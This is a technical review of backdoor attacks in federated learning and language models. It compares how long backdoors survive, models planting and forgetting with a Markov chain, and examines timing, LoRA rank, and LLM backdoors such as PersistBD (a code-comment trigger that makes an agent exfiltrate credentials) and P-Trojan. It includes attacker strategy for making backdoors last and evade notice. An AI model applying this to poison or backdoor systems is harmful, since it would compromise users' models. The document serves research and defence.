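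After 120 honest rounds, FCBA's attack success rate was 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs, both lower than on handwritten digits. But FCBA used more malicious clients than the older distributed attack, so we can't tell from its tests how much of its advantage comes from the combinations of trigger pieces.

### The attacks under one set of conditions

The BackFed benchmark, from Dao and colleagues, tested several of these attacks. In every test, a tenth of the clients were malicious, and the server sampled them at random over a 300-round attack window. The table shows results under FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers. The ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Testing continued for 300 rounds after the attack, and the longest 50%-lifespan recorded was 299 rounds.

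| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST ASR | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Patch split among clients | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The edge-case backdoor lasted four times as long as the fixed patch on FEMNIST, which may be partly because it started with a higher attack success rate. Its lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 doesn't show how quickly it fades, because its success rate never rose above 50.5% during the attack and so had little room to fall.

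On CIFAR-10, A3FL kept its ASR above 50% to the end of the test. The plain patch did so for 263 rounds, so the test was too short to show how much longer A3FL would have lasted. On FEMNIST, A3FL lasted 40 rounds, slightly less than the plain patch. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small grey images, which leave less room for an effective pattern. IBA lasted to the end of the test on both datasets, but its CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because an optimised trigger can work on an unpoisoned model.

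Dao and colleagues also found that the success of Neurotoxin and Chameleon depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same dataset. With separate datasets, the clients' masks and internal representations differed, and their updates pointed in different directions. Together they changed more of the parameters that honest clients use, which made forgetting easier. (A mask taken from the last global update would be the same for every client, so in these tests each client presumably estimated the honest gradient from its own data.)

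The benchmark gives malicious clients separate data, but an attacker who controls several clients could copy one dataset to all of them. The finding therefore limits the gains most when an attacker takes over existing clients and uses whatever data they hold.

With a plain patch, a lower server learning rate also made the backdoor last longer, because honest updates erased it more slowly once the attack had stopped, though the attacker took longer to plant it. Changes in setup like this can affect how long a backdoor lasts as much as the choice of attack does. On Reddit, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds in Zhang and colleagues' main test. Dao and colleagues planted one with enlarged updates and no special method to make it last, and it kept an ASR above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack. The server in their test didn't cap updates, a tenth of the clients were malicious, and the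 attack window was five times as long.

### Separating fragments from extra attackers

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of distributed backdoors with new experiments, tested whether splitting a trigger makes the backdoor last longer. None of the 19 studies it reviewed had compared a split trigger with the complete one while keeping the malicious clients the same, and 12 didn't report what happened after the attack stopped.

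They therefore ran the missing comparison. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and the attack window was 200 rounds. The team averaged the results over five random seeds. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, the ASR for the complete trigger was:

| Malicious clients and what they trained on | End of attack | 100 honest rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One, complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
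| One, complete trigger with Neurotoxin | 43.2% | 13.4% |
| Four, complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one fragment each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four, two overlapping fragments each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Using four malicious clients instead of one raised the attack success rate (ASR) after 100 honest rounds by 36 points. Splitting the trigger among the four clients lowered it by 9.6 points on average, though the result varied between seeds. When all four clients used the complete trigger, the backdoor retained 61% of its original ASR, compared with 33% for a single client. The additional poisoned updates evidently made the backdoor more durable as well as raising its initial ASR.

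Neurotoxin gave no benefit in this setting. Its backdoor started weaker than the ordinary one and kept about the same share of its attack success rate, 31% compared with 33%. In the other five combinations of dataset and network, it beat the ordinary attack by well under one point or not at all. Lian and colleagues warn that their adaptation may underperform the tuned original, so these results are weak evidence against the method itself, but they do suggest that using it doesn't guarantee a gain.

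They also tested an allocation like FCBA's. Fourteen malicious clients each trained on a different combination of trigger fragments, and in the control runs the same 14 trained on the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10, the combinations raised the ASR by 1.0 point at the end of the attack and by 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds, with a gain in every seed. Using 14 clients instead of one raised the ASR after 100 honest rounds by 58.2 points. On clothing images, the corresponding gains were 1.9 points from the combinations and 83.4 points from the additional clients. Combining fragments seems to slow decay a little, but FCBA's reported advantage over an attack with fewer malicious clients probably comes more from the additional poisoned updates.

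Splitting worked better when the fragments were far apart in the image. With the same four clients on CIFAR-10, widely spaced fragments led the complete trigger by 7.1 points at the end of the attack and by 16.6 after 100 honest rounds. The growing gap indicates that the backdoor from spaced fragments also faded more slowly. The lead also appeared in a second network and on grey CIFAR-10 images, but on traffic signs it was only 2.6 points. The researchers don't know whether the distance between the fragments or their position in the picture explains the lead. They added these runs after seeing the main results and describe them as exploratory.

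Each fragment also worked as a trigger on its own. In models trained on fragments, the best single fragment typically achieved 86% of the complete trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Researchers who track only the complete trigger's decay could therefore miss part of the backdoor.

Lian and colleagues also approximately reproduced the single-shot test behind the original claim for split triggers, in which four clients each submit one enlarged update. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of one client that attacked once, much as the original paper reported. But when four clients each used the complete trigger, their ASR was 22.8 points higher than the lone client's. One client that submitted four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of those four clients, so most of the extra persistence came from the number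 of poisoned updates.

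## How often and when the attacker takes part

Most measurements of decay begin when the attacker leaves for good. In a real system, the server may later sample the same malicious client again, or another client the attacker controls, and each new poisoned update can restore the backdoor after honest training has weakened it. The ASR then depends on how often the attacker refreshes the backdoor and how quickly honest clients erase it. The timing of the attack also matters, because users are exposed only to the ASR of the model they receive.

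### A Markov chain for planting and forgetting

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) describes this contest with a Markov chain, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In this setting, a model's owner assigns each training step in turn to a randomly chosen outside trainer. Each step is malicious with probability $p$ and honest with probability $q = 1 - p$.

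It takes $\tau$ malicious steps to install the backdoor, which here means raising the ASR to at least 50%. The backdoor then survives $\pi$ honest steps in a row, but $\pi + 1$ erase it. If a malicious step comes before then, the backdoor returns to full strength and the count of honest steps starts again.

The effect of an honest step on a half-installed backdoor is harder to pin down, so Seddik and colleagues work out two extremes. In the progress-preserving case, honest steps leave the attacker's partial progress intact. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in total, with gaps of any length, and the expected time to install the backdoor is

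$$\mu_I = \frac{\tau}{p} .$$

In the progress-resetting case, a single honest step wipes out all partial progress. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row, which takes an expected

$$\mu_I = \frac{1-p^{\tau}}{q\,p^{\tau}}$$

steps. If two malicious steps install the backdoor and a tenth of all steps are malicious, the expected times are 20 and 110 steps.

Erasing the backdoor also requires an unbroken run, this time of $\pi + 1$ honest steps. Swapping the roles of $p$ and $q$ gives the expected time for which an installed backdoor stays active:

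$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}} .$$

Once honest training has erased the backdoor, the chain goes back to the state just one malicious step short of installation. The expected time to return from there, $\mu'_I$, is $1/p$ if progress is preserved and $1/p^{\tau}$ if an honest step resets it. In the long run, the share of steps at which the backdoor is active is

$$P = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A + \mu'_I} .$$

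In the progress-preserving case this simplifies a great deal:

$$P = \frac{\dfrac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}}{\dfrac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}} + \dfrac{1}{p}} = 1 - q^{\pi+1} .$$

This is the chance that at least one of the last $\pi + 1$ steps was malicious. It doesn't depend on the number of steps needed to install the backdoor, because that number only delays the first installation. It doesn't depend on the length of training either, so an owner can't lower it by training for longer with the same mix of trainers.

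Seddik and colleagues calibrated the chain on an image network and got $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 27$. The table shows the results of their formulas for those values.

| Malicious share of steps | Expected steps to install (preserving / resetting) | Expected steps active once installed | Long-run share of time active (preserving / resetting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 / 10,100 | 32 | 25% / 0.3% |
| 5% | 40 / 420 | 64 | 76% / 14% |
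| 10% | 20 / 110 | 181 | 95% / 64% |
| 20% | 10 / 30 | 2,580 | 99.8% / 99% |

An attacker who takes part in 1% of steps barely extends how long the backdoor lasts, since 28 honest steps would erase it. At 20%, runs of 28 honest steps are so rare that the backdoor is almost always active, whichever case applies.

At low malicious shares, the results for the two cases differ greatly, and the resetting case is also sensitive to $\tau$. If installation took three malicious steps in a row instead of two, the 64% at a malicious share of 10% would fall to 15%. When $p$ is small, the preserving case depends almost entirely on $p(\pi + 1)$. An attacker who takes part a tenth as often can therefore make up for it with a backdoor that lasts about ten times as long, so methods that make backdoors more persistent are most useful to attackers who rarely take part.

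In the paper's table of results, the column headed $\mu'_I$ actually holds $\mu_I$. For $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 10$ and $\pi = 5$, it lists 20 and 2,046 steps, which are the times to install the backdoor from scratch. The return times are 2 and 1,024 steps. The table's success rates, 98.4% and 11.0%, are correct because they use the return times.

### When half the trainers are malicious

Seddik and colleagues also trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. The malicious trainers added a small patch to 30% of the images in their batches to make the model classify dogs as birds. After 10,000 steps, the ASR averaged 99.5% over ten runs, compared with 99.8% with a single trainer, so the honest trainers had almost no effect on it.

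The chain predicts this, because with $p = 0.5$ the chance that 28 given steps are all honest is about one in 268 million. However, the ASR also dropped from time to time and then recovered. If those drops went below 50%, honest training must sometimes have disabled the backdoor in far fewer than 28 steps.

In another set of runs, the owner audited a random 10% of the steps. The simulated audit detected 90% of the malicious steps it examined. The owner rejected those updates and reduced the offending trainer's weight in later selections by 20%. The ASR fell to 7.2%, main-task accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the audits added 2.8% to the computing time.

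Audits alone stop only 9% of malicious steps, so the lower selection weights must account for most of the improvement. But the penalty described in the paper looks too mild to do that. Even if malicious trainers kept taking half of the steps, the owner would catch them about 450 times in 10,000 steps, or nine times each. Nine cuts of 20% would reduce each trainer's weight to 0.13, which would still give malicious trainers about 12% of the steps. In the chain, that share would keep the backdoor active roughly 70% to 96% of the time. Perhaps the simulation reduced the weight of the whole malicious group after each catch, which would cut its share to around 0.5%, or the backdoor faded faster than the calibrated values suggest.

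A federated server couldn't simply copy this scheme. The owner needs the data the trainer used to check a training step by repeating it, and in federated learning that data stays with the client.

### From one trainer at a time to many at once

The percentages in the table don't apply to FedAvg either. Seddik and colleagues' trainers act one at a time, so a malicious trainer fully controls its step. Under FedAvg, a malicious client shares each round with honest clients, whose updates dilute the attack and begin to erase the backdoor in the same round. The time units also differ, because each of the 27 honest steps is a single batch, and a client that takes 14 local steps per round would complete 27 in about two rounds.

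If a share $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server samples $m$ clients per round, a round includes at least one malicious client with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. With ten clients per round and a malicious share of 10%, this happens in 65% of rounds. Malicious clients therefore take part in many more rounds than in the one-at-a-time setting, but the attack in each round is weaker.

An attacker can avoid the dilution through model replacement if the server doesn't cap updates. One malicious client is then enough to install the backdoor, and a version of the progress-preserving formula applies. For a backdoor that lasts $L$ rounds, the chance that it is active is roughly the chance that the server picked at least one malicious client in the last $L$ rounds,

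$$1-(1-p)^{mL} .$$

If the server randomly selects 100 of 10,000 clients each round and one of the 10,000 is malicious, the chance that the malicious client is selected at least once within a backdoor's lifetime is 18% if the backdoor lasts 20 rounds and 63% if it lasts 100.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor attack can succeed with very few malicious clients. In their word-prediction task, an attacker who used model replacement and controlled 0.01% of the clients achieved a mean attack success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server sampled 100 clients per round, so on average it picked a malicious one only about once in those 100 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned its training data needed 2.5% of the clients for a similar result. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients matched data poisoning with 20%.

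When the server does cap updates, the attacker has to build up the backdoor over several rounds. A simple calculation shows how much the frequency matters. Suppose each malicious turn adds 1 unit of strength to the backdoor, each round leaves 90% of the existing strength, and the ASR is high only while the strength is above 2. If the attacker takes part once every $J$ rounds, the strength just after each attack levels off at

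$$1 + 0.9^{J} + 0.9^{2J} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9^{J}} .$$

With an attack every third round, the backdoor's strength peaks at 3.7 and never falls below 2 between attacks. With an attack every fifth round, it peaks at 2.4, and the backdoor works in two rounds out of five. With an attack every tenth round, it peaks at 1.5, so the backdoor never works, however long the attacker continues. The calculation ignores that an attacker may add less when the backdoor is already strong, but it shows how a small change in participation can decide whether an attack succeeds.

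Attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive by slowing its decay between the rounds they take part in. Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin with the attacker taking part in every other round, and its backdoor still lasted longer than the ordinary one. They attribute this to honest training erasing less of the Neurotoxin backdoor between attacks.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker 100 turns at random points in the first 500 rounds, with a cap on the size of updates. Only 100 of the run's 20,000 updates were malicious. At the end of training, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 20%, and the one planted by their Anticipate attack, which plans for later honest updates, had 60%. In CIFAR-10 tests with 30 attack rounds in a row, the average ASRs after the last attack were much closer, at 64% and 68%. Planning ahead may help more when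 turns are spread out, although these tests also differ in length and in how they score the backdoor.

### Are sparse attacks more persistent?

A strong backdoor needs frequent poisoning, but the backdoor that fades most slowly might come from less frequent poisoning. Kaur and colleagues compared continuous attacks with sparse ones, in which the malicious client poisoned only some rounds of the attack window. Four organisations trained a shared model on surveillance videos, all taking part in every round. The malicious one held 38% of the training videos and started its attack in round 50 of 1,000.

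Under FedAvg, the ASR took 53 rounds to settle below 25% after the continuous attack and 250 rounds after the sparse attack. Kaur and colleagues conclude that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that erodes quickly, while gradual poisoning creates one that resists dilution.

That result comes from one of five settings. The malicious client updated only the coordinates that had changed least, and the researchers varied the share of coordinates it used. For each share, the table gives the number of rounds until the ASR settled below 25% under FedAvg and its FedProx variant.

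| Share of coordinates | FedAvg, sparse | FedAvg, continuous | FedProx, sparse | FedProx, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 53 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 127 | 81 | 134 | 90 |
| 15% | 58 | 70 | 84 | 92 |
| 20% | 55 | 95 | 160 | 179 |
| 25% | 111 | 110 | 109 | 120 |
| Mean | 120 | 82 | 119 | 136 |

Under FedAvg, the sparse attack took clearly longer to settle than the continuous attack in two of the five settings and less time in two others. Under FedProx, the continuous attack took longer in four of the five. The attack that took longer on average also differed between the two methods, so these data don't show that sparse attacks are generally more persistent.

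The differences also appear only at low ASRs. Under FedAvg, the mean peak ASR was 77% for continuous attacks and 57% for sparse ones, but in every setting the ASR settled below 50% within the first 20 rounds, the shortest time the researchers could record. Settling times are also unreliable at around 25%, because of random variation between rounds and anomalies that even an unattacked model would miss.

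Spreading out an attack could plausibly make the backdoor last longer. Between the attacker's turns, honest training erases the parts of the backdoor that lie in steep directions of the honest loss. The attacker repairs the backdoor on its next turn, and each repair may add a little more in flat directions. If the attacker poisons every round, the backdoor soon works perfectly on the attacker's own examples, so later updates may add less. Liu and colleagues' control runs fit this explanation, because spreading out the poison made an attack more persistent, but those runs also had more poisoned rounds.

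The sparse attacks in the surveillance test had a clearer advantage in how little they reduced main-task accuracy, which fell by 1.7% on average under FedAvg, compared with 7.5% for continuous attacks. An operator who watches only the model's accuracy is less likely to notice them.

### When the attack never stops

Many federated systems keep training as their data change, so the period in which an attacker can take part may never end. A server can try to filter out malicious updates, but some will get through, and a backdoor can gradually build up from them. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) calls this build-up "backdoor leakage".

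They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits for 12,000 rounds, with 3% of the clients in each round malicious. The existing defences they compared included filters that discard unusual updates, caps on the size of updates, and added noise. The attack success rate (ASR) eventually approached 100% under every one of these defences. It also came close to 100% on CIFAR-10, and reached around 85% and 70% on two harder image datasets. With 15% of the clients malicious, the ASR on digits reached at least 98.7% within 1,200 rounds under all of these defences.

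If honest training doesn't erase the poison that gets through a filter, the filter delays the backdoor but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a backdoor needs 100 units of displacement in a flat direction and malicious clients add one unit per round. Without a filter, this takes 100 rounds. A filter that removes 95% of the poison extends it to 2,000 rounds, and one that removes 99% extends it to 10,000. In a direction where honest training does reduce the displacement, the displacement levels off, and a good enough filter can keep it too small for the backdoor to work.

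Short tests can therefore make a filter look much better than it is. In the digit experiment with 3% malicious clients, Wang and colleagues found an ASR of no more than 1% when main-task accuracy reached 99%, so a test that stopped there would have found almost no backdoor. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor before the main task, so stopping early wouldn't have helped.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) similarly reports that, under continuous attack, the existing defences in its comparison made the attack success rate rise more slowly than plain averaging did, but the rate still ended above 50% with all of them.

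Constant poisoning doesn't always produce such a strong backdoor. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients fine-tuned an image model whose main feature-extracting network stayed frozen. Three malicious clients had 34% of the weight in the average, and 6.8% of all training images carried the trigger. After 50 rounds of FedAvg, the ASR was only 22%. Freezing most of the network leaves fewer parameters in which a backdoor could accumulate, though 50 rounds is also a short test compared with 12,000.

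Wang and colleagues' own defence limits how long poison can accumulate. The server trains a main model on all updates and a "shadow" model on filtered updates. It stops training the shadow model early and restarts it from scratch when the data change. If the main model predicts the attacker's target class, the server uses the shadow model's prediction instead. On digits with 3% malicious clients, this kept the ASR at 0.1%.

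An attacker who knows the schedule can still choose when to concentrate its effort. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled an average of 30% of the clients over 150 rounds, with a larger share during the 30 rounds in which the server was setting up its filter. The ASR stayed below 5% as long as the malicious share in those 30 rounds was under 40%. It rose as the share approached 60%, because the attack was corrupting the filter. At higher shares it fell again, because the attacker had too few clients left in the remaining rounds to exploit the damage.

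An attack can also become more successful without the attacker becoming more active, if there is less honest data to counteract the poison. In another test, 15% of the clients were malicious and kept the same poisoned images throughout, while honest clients' examples of the attacker's class became scarcer. The ASR under the shadow-model defence was 15% when poisoned images made up 26% of all the examples labelled with that class, and 75% when they made up 64%.

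### Attacks shortly before training ends

An attack just before the end of training avoids decay because training stops before honest rounds can erase the backdoor. If a backdoor lasts 100 rounds and training runs for 5,000, a single attack at a random time has about a 2% chance of still working in the final model. With the same backdoor, an attacker who can choose to attack in the last 100 rounds is almost certain to succeed.

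A backdoor inserted late in training may also fade more slowly over the remaining rounds, because the model is converging and the learning rate is falling.

Small differences in timing may not matter if the model has already converged. *SPA* (2025) describes a ten-round attack that was effective and persistent whether it began at round 2,000 or round 2,090. The two start times are only 90 rounds apart, so the test doesn't compare an attack in the middle of training with one just before release.

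A client can't choose when the server selects it, which makes a late attack harder to arrange. But an attacker who controls many clients can have them behave honestly until training is nearly over and then poison every update the server requests from them. If one client in 10,000 is malicious and the server samples 100 per round without capping updates, the attacker has a 63% chance of being selected at least once in the last 100 rounds.

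Seddik and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the end date secret, so an attacker can't save its effort for the last few steps. It has to attack throughout, or attack at some point and hope that the backdoor lasts long enough. Wen and colleagues likewise assume that attackers know neither the total number of rounds nor how many turns they will get.

Keeping the date secret also makes audits more useful. With the calibrated $\tau = 2$, an attacker who knew the date could install the backdoor with two malicious steps at the end. If audits catch 9% of malicious steps, both steps would go undetected 83% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the date and has to keep poisoning for 50 steps has a 99% chance of being detected at least once, and is less likely to be selected after that.

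Keeping the end date of training secret doesn't lower the success rate of an attacker who is active all the time. The long-run figures from the Markov chain already apply to a model that the owner takes at an arbitrary moment. If 10% of the steps are malicious, the backdoor still has a 64% to 95% chance of being active on the hidden end date.

The end date of training may also be hard to hide. Seddik and colleagues allow the attacker to know the training recipe, and if it includes a falling learning rate, the attacker could estimate fairly well how much training is left. In federated learning, a malicious client can also test each global model it downloads and notice when accuracy stops improving.

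Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that if training continues after deployment, only the model's lifetime limits the attacker's opportunities. Each release is a new chance for a backdoor to reach users. In the progress-preserving case with 1% of the steps malicious, a release has a 25% chance of containing an active backdoor. Over ten releases far enough apart to be independent, the chance that at least one contains it is 94%, compared with about 3% in the progress-resetting case.

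## Persistence in language models and low-rank adapters

Most of the lifespans so far come from small networks trained from scratch. Organisations that want to use a large model usually start with one pretrained on a huge dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own task. Backdoors might fade more slowly in fine-tuning, because the model starts close to a good solution and honest clients' updates soon become small. Training may also end before many honest rounds have passed.

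Many projects also freeze the pretrained parameters and train only a small set of new ones, which saves memory and communication. The effect on backdoor decay is hard to predict, because honest training changes less of the model, but the backdoor and the honest task have to share the few parameters that change.

### How low-rank adapters work

A common method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In place of a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, the model uses

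$$W = W_0 + c\,BA ,$$

where $c$ is a fixed scaling constant, $B$ is a matrix with only $r$ columns and $A$ is one with only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. Clients leave $W_0$ alone, train $A$ and $B$ (together called an adapter), and send only the adapter to the server.

Low-rank adapters greatly reduce the number of parameters that clients train. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-2 adapter for it has only 3,072. The image model that Vuillod and colleagues fine-tuned has 85.9 million parameters. At rank 2, clients trained about 81,400 parameters, or 0.1% of that number, which is the total for 24 such adapters and a final layer for ten classes. At rank 32, the total would be about 1.2 million.

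LoRA also restricts the direction of each training step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the honest loss with respect to the full matrix $W$. Ordinary fine-tuning would change $W$ by $-\eta G$, but a small step on $A$ and $B$ changes it by about

$$-\eta c^2\left(G A^\top A + B B^\top G\right) .$$

Any part of $G$ that is orthogonal to both the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$ disappears from this expression. If erasing a backdoor requires that part, honest training can't make the correction directly. But a malicious client that trains an adapter is restricted in the same way, so its backdoor will tend to lie where honest clients' updates can reach it. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger.

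### Rank and lifespan in a vision transformer

Vuillod and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The model was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the clients adapted it to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use. The server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round for 1,500 rounds and capped the size of their updates. Five clients were malicious and added the trigger to a quarter of their images.

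The team compared a plain red patch, the same patch split into four pieces, Neurotoxin and A3FL. They ran each attack with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 32, 8 and 2. Every version of the model reached about 97% accuracy on the main task. The table shows the 60%-lifespan of the plain patch after a 200-round attack, on EuroSAT and two other datasets.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
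|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 330 rounds | 767 | 960 | more than 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |
| Traffic signs | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |

The backdoor lasted longer at lower ranks on all three datasets. The paper doesn't make clear when it starts counting lifespans, but this doesn't affect the order, because a different starting point would shift all the figures in the same row by the same amount.

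A 30-round attack gave the opposite result, with lower-rank backdoors fading sooner. A3FL's 60%-lifespan fell from 400 rounds at rank 32 to 90 at rank 8. Low rank slows all learning, including that of the backdoor. With the plain patch, the ASR took 30 rounds to reach 95% at rank 32 and 53 rounds at rank 2, so a 30-round attack on the rank-2 model ended well before the backdoor reached full strength. The patch's final ASR was 83% at rank 2, compared with 92% at rank 32.

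Low rank therefore helps an attacker who has plenty of time but hinders one who doesn't. With two malicious clients, the rank-2 backdoor needed 186 of the 200 attack rounds to reach 95%. Its lifespan was then 589 rounds, close to the 577 at rank 32.

Vuillod and colleagues think that low-rank adapters slow all of federated training, including the overwriting of the backdoor. They plotted the model's internal representations of triggered images. At the end of the attack, these images were close to the attacker's class in both the fully fine-tuned model and the rank-2 model. A thousand rounds later, they had returned to their true classes in the fully fine-tuned model but still formed a separate cluster in the rank-2 model.

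The team also measured how far the parameters moved every 50 rounds. Late in training, the standard deviation of the changes was about 50 times smaller at rank 2 than with full fine-tuning. Much of that gap may come from the calculation. If it included the frozen parameters, the zero change in 99.9% of the model would alone make the standard deviation about 32 times smaller. The same reasoning predicts a factor of 8.5 at rank 32, where the measured factor was about 10. The trained parameters may have moved nearly as much as they would have in full fine-tuning.

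Every version also used the same learning rate, which complicates the comparison. The rank-2 model took 12 rounds to reach 95% accuracy and the rank-32 model took 6, so a developer might well raise the rate at rank 2 to compensate. That would probably make the backdoor fade sooner too, and the experiments don't show how much of the difference between ranks would remain.

Vuillod and colleagues also found a way to speed up forgetting in low-rank adapters. Every five rounds, they reset a different 1% of the columns of one adapter matrix and of the rows of the other to their starting values, and the clients then retrained them. At rank 2, the plain backdoor faded within a few hundred rounds, and main-task accuracy changed by less than 0.5%. Like weight decay, resetting works even in directions where the honest clients' gradient is zero.

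These experiments led the team to criticise how researchers usually compare attacks. They attribute A3FL's long lifespan in tests with short attack windows to how quickly it implants its backdoor. With a 200-round window, the split patch did particularly well under full fine-tuning, but at rank 2 both the split patch and Neurotoxin did worse than the plain patch.

The attacks also need different resources, which a ranking by lifespan alone doesn't show. The original test of the split patch used four times as many malicious clients as its baseline, and the split patch looked weaker in later papers that gave both attacks the same number. Neurotoxin requires control over a client's training, while the plain patch only requires access to its data. A3FL took more than 20 times as long to run as the other attacks.

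### Language models under further clean training

Vuillod and colleagues name language models as the next step for this work. Three recent studies measure how well backdoors in language models persist through clean training, but all three use centralised training, in which a single developer trains the model without clients or averaging.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters during pretraining. A trigger phrase made the model switch from English to German. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the ASR fell slowly.

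They did this with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three backdoors started at nearly the same ASR but faded differently. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which one looks more persistent depends on when the measurement stops.

In a separate run, Souly and colleagues trained the model on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on about 1,000 clean ones. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The linear model of decay can produce such a curve if the backdoor is spread over directions with very different curvatures. This run also used the lowest learning rate of the original schedule, which would have slowed the decay.

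The pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues caution that they tested this on fairly small models and used only supervised fine-tuning. They also note that other work has found backdoors that survived in larger models.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined post-training more closely in software-engineering agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to fix bugs. The trigger was a comment in the code that made the agent issue a command to send out secret credentials.

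The hypothetical developer receives the backdoored model and trains it on clean tasks. The model first went through 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates successful examples, and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for fixing the bug. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100%. The table also includes PersistBD, the researchers' own attack, which prepares the backdoor to survive this training.

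| Model size | Backdoor | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely affected what was left. But reinforcement learning ran for only a twentieth as many steps, so this doesn't show that it removes less of the backdoor per step. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's task, the ordinary backdoor's ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 test cases, this rise could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it is reproducible.

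Planting the backdoor in the largest model also cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 34% to 7%. That drop would give a developer good reason to reject the model before training began.

To explain why some backdoors survive, Zhan and colleagues look at a single step of honest training. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss $F_m$, and let $g_h$ be the gradient of the honest loss. To a first approximation,

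$$F_m(w - \eta g_h) \approx F_m(w) - \eta\, g_m \cdot g_h .$$

A backdoor should last longer if the attacker's loss starts very low, or if the malicious gradient $g_m$ and the honest gradient $g_h$ point in similar directions. If $g_m \cdot g_h$ is positive, honest training strengthens the backdoor.

The team tested both predictions by making many versions of one backdoored model. When they varied the backdoor's initial strength and kept the alignment of the gradients roughly fixed, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest versions to 95% for the strongest. Better alignment also generally raised the success rate. PersistBD increases both strength and alignment before the attacker releases the model.

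### When protecting old skills protects the backdoor

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, an attack that also relies on alignment. The attacker searches for trigger words that make training on poisoned examples push the model in much the same direction as training on clean ones. When a film review contains the trigger, the backdoored model refuses to classify the review's sentiment.

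The researchers then fine-tuned the model twice, as an honest user might, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems. The table shows the ASR at release and after each stage for two small models, with 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words as trigger | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
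| Trigger optimised only for initial success | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The edited backdoor persisted as well as P-Trojan, but its ASR was much lower to begin with, so high persistence does not imply a high ASR.

Alignment alone does not reliably predict whether a backdoor will persist. In a third model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the cosine similarity of the two gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-word trigger. Both values are positive, so the first-order formula predicts that clean training would strengthen both backdoors. Yet the rare-word backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to 70% after training on the clean film reviews. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients only at the output of the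 model's last layer, and gradients also change during training.

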